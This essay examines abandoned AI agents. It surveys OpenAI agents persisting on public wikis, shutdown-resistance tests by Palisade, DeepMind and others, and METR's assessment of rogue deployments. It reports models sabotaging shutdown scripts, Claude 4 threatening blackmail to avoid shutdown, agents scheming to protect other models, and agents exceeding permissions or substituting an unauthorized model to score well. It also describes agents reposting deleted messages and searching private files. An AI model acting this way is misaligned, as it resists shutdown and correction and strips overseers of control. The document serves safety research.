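Agents also posted on sites other than the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Some of the activity came before the first posts in the researchers' original report, and some came after the last. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers had traced likely agent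 activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, and most had not been linked to any company.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and published the results on 5 October in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, almost all in areas set aside for practice. Other agents, probably OpenAI's too, wrote notes about their tasks on a public note-taking tool, but the notes did not lead to coordination. The foundation stresses how much effort it took to work out whose agents had done what.

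A message board took hold on DseWiki but not on Wikipedia, possibly because DseWiki had one moderator and Wikipedia has many volunteer editors. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because agents that already had a working board had little reason to start another. The agents also made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's services, and the foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

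A dormant site can store an agent's messages but can't run the agent. The messages described in the published accounts are answers, tips and warnings, but an agent whose instructions and memory are small text files could store those files in the same places, and a later agent could pick them up. Someone cleaning up after an agent that can write to public websites would then have to look well beyond the agent's own machine. The owner of a dormant wiki can close it to new edits in a few minutes, which would protect that wiki, but the agents could still find another.

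### Compared with a worm after a takedown

Unlike the worms, OpenAI's agents could change their methods, but they depended entirely on a company that could switch them off.

| | Conficker and PlugX | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Response to losing a channel | Kept calling the old address or the day's list | Made backups or built another channel |
| Source of new methods | The worm's authors | The agents themselves |
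| Who paid for the machines | Owners of infected computers | OpenAI, and the owners of a few outside sites |
| How people ended it | Cleaned computers one at a time, or sent PlugX a deletion command | Stopped the agents and locked away the model |
| Speed | Half of Conficker's infections gone in about 77 weeks | Ten days from the alert of 19 July to the last shutdown |

OpenAI would not have had the advantage in the last row if nobody had been running the agents. But OpenAI also kept supplying new agents. It launched tens of thousands of them in its hacking tests, and each test brought more to the shared server. The agents that built the second board came from the tests it restarted on 7 July. No new agents join an abandoned agent unless it can copy itself or persuade someone to start more.

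The agents were also doing what OpenAI had asked, in ways it had not intended. They were trying to get answers to test questions, and the messages helped. A deletion was an obstacle to finishing a task, so avoiding it doesn't show that an agent would resist removal after its task had ended. The set-up also encouraged extreme persistence. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, gave agents far more time to think than its customers' agents get, and turned off many of its usual safeguards. In OpenAI's later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they used the software and standing instructions that ordinary customers get. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a large difference would be unsurprising.

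In other ways, the two episodes are a better guide to abandonment. For four weeks on the wiki, nobody effectively supervised the agents, even though OpenAI could have stopped them on any day. Abandonment also creates impossible tasks. When a login expires or a supplier closes an account, an agent that still has the old job is in much the same position as the one that could not open its spreadsheet files. If the job is daily, an abandoned agent can fail at it every day for months. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they worked on them for longer.

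An abandoned agent might simply wait for help, as the agents in the Shapira trial often did. The OpenAI agents had no person to ask during their tasks, and some asked one another instead.

If OpenAI had disappeared in mid-June and stopped paying for its agents, nearly everything in the two episodes would have ended. But the pages on DseWiki would have stayed online because somebody else was paying for the site, and the moderator would still have had weeks of deleting to do.

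## Tests of whether agents accept being shut down

The agents on DseWiki put their messages back after a moderator deleted them, but nobody there tested whether an agent would stop when ordered to. Palisade Research, which ran the four-country chain of copies, has done that test many times. When a language model disables a shutdown script, nobody has written that step for it. Old software offers no precedent for this, because Conficker's programmers wrote its defences and a smart contract has none.

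### A maths test with a shutdown notice

In Palisade's test, an agent works through a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it receives a notice that its machine will shut down the next time it runs the command. The agent can change the shutdown script. Palisade counts a run as resistance if the agent gets round the shutdown and goes on to later problems.

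Palisade published its first results in May 2025. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each model sabotaged the shutdown, with and without an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". The last row comes from Palisade's July 2025 post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

| Model | No instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown |
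|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 79 | 7 |
| OpenAI codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus | 0 | 0 |

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, resisted once in 100 runs after receiving the instruction.

The instruction made a large difference, so it matters whether an abandoned agent ever received one. Someone who sets up an agent to collect prices probably won't include an instruction about shutdown, and nobody will add one after that person has left, so the agent belongs in the left-hand column.

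Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 explicitly that shutdown came before the task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

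The models Palisade tested also resisted more often when it moved the sentence about shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI says it trained o3 to put the developer's instructions first. In these follow-up tests, codex-mini prevented shutdown 47% of the time, despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade could not explain why.

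### Did the models understand the order?

Some readers of the first results objected that Palisade had given the models two conflicting orders, to solve all the problems and to let the machine shut down before they could finish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this objection in 2025 with their own version of the maths task. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

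| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| It had problems to solve | 7% |
| It should also allow a shutdown if a notice came | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over everything else, and it should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after its machine was wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown notice came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

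The 7% compliance rate looks far worse than Palisade's result for the same model, which sabotaged the shutdown in only nine of 100 runs. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, while DeepMind's researchers also counted runs in which the model handed in its answers early, saved its work or looked at the script. Someone cleaning up an abandoned agent would care much more about sabotage than about an agent that saves its work first.

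Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the notice because it interpreted this as complying. The instructions in the third row also removed that confusion by telling it to keep asking for problems. The same wording ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

Palisade's July post addressed the charge of ambiguity with four increasingly blunt wordings, and some OpenAI models still disabled the script after reading the bluntest. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's wordings in their own set-up and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent replication, found the same pattern in o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's.

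A test that finds no resistance to shutdown can still miss rare failures. If a model resisted with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in n independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and 100 runs with up to about 3%. An operator with 10,000 agents could have about 30 that resist at a rate of 0.3%.

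Ambiguity explains most of what Palisade saw in the maths test. That is only mildly reassuring about abandoned agents, because DeepMind's researchers found their wording by reading the model's reasoning and correcting each misunderstanding, whereas the former employee in the nightly-script example would have written one quick paragraph. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work in other settings, and Palisade has since seen resistance in one. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog that a language model steered around a room containing a red shutdown button. When the model detected a person pressing the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, telling it to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it.

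*The Law of Stop*, a legal paper from September 2026, concludes that however firm an instruction is, it remains one of several considerations the model weighs. It also lists weaknesses in the tests as a whole: the dilemmas are artificial, the models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how often agents resist in ordinary use. This suspicion appears in Gemini's reasoning, which considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where the model had no instruction about shutdown and failed to comply.

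*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tries to make the test look more like real work by adding a shutdown mechanism to existing programming benchmarks and to logs of developers' real sessions. It uses six kinds of interruption that resemble those in actual use, and tests seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. Some agents still failed to stop, and the reasons they gave included putting the task first.

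### Finishing the job or staying alive

An agent doesn't need any wish to survive in order to resist shutdown, because an unfinished task is reason enough. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about this, which Thorstad sets out. A simplified version needs only expected values. Let R be the value, by the agent's own goals, of what happens if it keeps running, and S the value if it shuts down. If the chance of shutdown is g when the agent leaves the button alone and a lower number f when it interferes, then interfering gains it:

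(g − f) × (R − S)

Reducing the chance of shutdown raises an agent's expected credit whenever its credit for finishing the task (R) is greater than its credit if it is shut down (S). Suppose an agent gets credit only for a finished list of problems, so that R = 1 and S = 0. If interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%, its expected credit rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

Thornley assumes that tampering with the shutdown button matters to the agent only for its effects. An agent that cares about following instructions violates that assumption. If c is how much it minds disobeying, it interferes only when it would gain more than c, and a blunter instruction raises c. That would explain why Palisade's strongest wording worked when its milder ones did not. Thorstad answers Thornley with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog would still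 rather eat it, but it also prefers to obey when given an order.

Some results hint at self-preservation. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Palisade found that resistance rose substantially when it told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the story as fiction.

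The evidence for a motive to finish the task is stronger than the evidence for a survival drive. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown in every run when the notice came after they had submitted their answers, and the prospect of replacement by a newer model did not change their behaviour. One reader of Palisade's post told o4-mini and codex-mini, in effect, that they would earn their points by letting the shutdown happen. Adding the "never run again" warning to those instructions did not noticeably increase resistance. If the models had a survival instinct, they should have resisted even when the task called for shutdown. Palisade's researchers also do not think a survival drive explains most of what they saw.

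Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who doubts that "survival" is the right word for a model editing a shutdown script. A rabbit constantly rebuilds its own tissues and is alive only while it does so, and the model does nothing comparable. Marshall also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody thinks fears death even though it keeps itself going by returning to its charger when the battery runs low.

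An agent might resist shutdown to finish its job or to survive, and the person doing the cleanup needs different measures for each motive. An agent that only wants to finish its job should stop when somebody it trusts tells it the job is over. That news would not stop an agent that wants to survive, which might hide or copy itself even with nothing left to do. But the daily price table has no end date, and the employee who could have declared the job over has left, so the agent has a reason to keep running every day, much as if it wanted to survive. An agent might also protect things other than itself. On DseWiki the agents saved their messages, and an agent attached to the price table might accept its own shutdown after leaving a script to continue the work.

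Some companies now use agents to find and delete idle servers. They may soon use agents to remove other agents, and the agents given that job may have their own reasons to refuse. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported in April that models would scheme and deceive to keep other models from being shut down. In tests at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, described by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, agents told to switch off another system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, for example by changing the shutdown scripts. One agent called the shutdown attempted murder. Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. These tests were also staged, but a company that uses an agent for cleanup should check afterwards that the servers are gone.

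### METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies

An agent's inclination to resist shutdown matters little if it can't get away with resisting. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could, using its access to those companies' most capable internal models. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

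METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, which include tests like Palisade's. It relied more on incidents from companies' own records and on its own difficult tasks. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, and METR again identified the motive as finishing the job or appearing to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

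80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an incident much like the nightly script's failed login. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for a task, and was given the password to an account that had run out of credit. It worked out that only the results would be scored, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Nobody had suggested a replacement, and Opus 4.6 found one only to get a good score.

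Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. When METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell good plans for evading the company's oversight from bad ones, they did barely better than chance. In another test, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts, which is further evidence that self-funding agents would have struggled in early 2026. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He found serious gaps in the monitoring, but estimated that a model that took enough steps to achieve anything would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

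METR judged that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from "an active investigation by the company", or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Vermes quotes this passage in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, along with METR's warning that it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". The events at OpenAI in July fit both statements, since the message board came back after a partial cleanup but not after a full one. METR planned to repeat the study later in 2026.

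The reassuring half of METR's judgement holds only if somebody investigates. An AI company has security staff, billing records and a strong reason to do so. A small firm whose only technical employee has left has only the bill, which the accounts department pays without reading. An agent there wouldn't need to hide, because nobody would investigate. METR's finding about minimal deployments is more relevant to abandonment, because a forgotten agent already has a minimal deployment, with a machine and passwords that somebody gave it.

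### When nobody gives the order

In every shutdown test, someone gives an order or presses a button, but an abandoned agent may never get a shutdown request. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down on request, do not try to prevent such requests, and "otherwise pursue goals competently". An agent could meet all three conditions and still spend ten years emailing a price table that nobody reads. Thorstad's example of a dog doesn't cover this case either, because without an order the dog eats what it found.

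An older, broader definition, by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, fits abandoned agents better. It also requires that an agent tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. Thorstad leaves these conditions aside because he is studying how agents respond to requests. When the only person who could stop an agent has left, its shutdown button has in effect broken, and an agent that met the broader definition would try to find someone to replace that person.

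Someone other than the owner may try to stop the agent. A hosting company's reminders about an unpaid bill are a kind of shutdown notice, and they may arrive in a mailbox that the agent reads. But a careful agent should not obey everyone who tells it to stop. In the Shapira trial, a stranger got an agent to shut down by copying its owner's display name, which was a security failure. An agent that had learned to reject such orders might also reject a genuine one from the hosting company or the police. They could still switch off the machine, preferably without announcing it in advance.

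There is at least one account of agents reacting to an operator's silence, but it comes from one anonymous X user and nobody has verified it. NDTV reported in October 2026 that the user, who claims to be an AI researcher, had two agents running on a laptop with OpenClaw, the software used in the Shapira trial. The user had been ill and went to bed without telling them. At about 11 p.m. one agent asked the other whether it had heard anything. Over the next six hours they exchanged more than 60 messages, searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's home address and looked for a way to reach the emergency services, but they had no means of making a call. The user was touched and has since given them a way to make calls.

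If the story is true, the agents treated a night's sleep as an emergency and went through private files to deal with it. They probably did so because the preceding conversation was full of concern for a sick person, so another agent might react differently. An agent with a price table to send would have less reason to worry and might not notice the silence.

### How long to wait

An agent has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as abandonment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator leaves for good once every three years on average. Call this rate d, so d = 1/3 a year. Let s be the number of times a year that the operator is out of touch for at least a given length of time and then comes back. Once a silence has lasted that long, the chance that the operator has gone for good is:

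d / (d + s)

| Silence has lasted | Temporary silences that long | Chance that the operator has gone |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Two a year | 14% |
| Three weeks | One in five years | 63% |
| Two months | One in twenty years | 87% |

An operator who has been silent for a week is most likely on holiday, so an agent that deleted everything would usually be making a mistake. After two months of silence, the agent would be wrong to carry on.

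An agent could respond in stages. After a week without an answer, it could stop spending more money or opening new accounts, but keep sending the price table. After three weeks, it could write to a second person whom the operator had named at the start, so that nobody would have to search private files for a contact. After two months, it could save its records, delete the servers and scheduled jobs it had created, give up its passwords and stop. It would have to give up the passwords last because it needs them to delete the servers.

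The right delay also depends on what the agent does, and the operator has to settle it in advance. An agent that maintains a price table can be restarted in a few minutes if it stops too early, but keeping it running costs money every month and leaves a working password on a machine that nobody checks. For an agent that backs up a clinic's records, stopping is the greater danger, so its instructions should tell it to contact a named successor and keep working until that person answers.

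A rule like this would still depend on the agent applying it honestly. An agent that prioritizes finishing its work might treat an automatic out-of-office reply as a sign that its operator is still there. It would be safer for somebody other than the agent to keep the count, as with Zittrain's time limit.

Researchers could test this with small changes to existing experiments. *ShutdownMod* interrupts agents in the middle of realistic programming work, and a similar test could stop the operator's replies and record whether the agent kept spending, looked for other accounts or wound down its work. A daily job would be the best test case, because the agent would never reach the point at which Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown every time.
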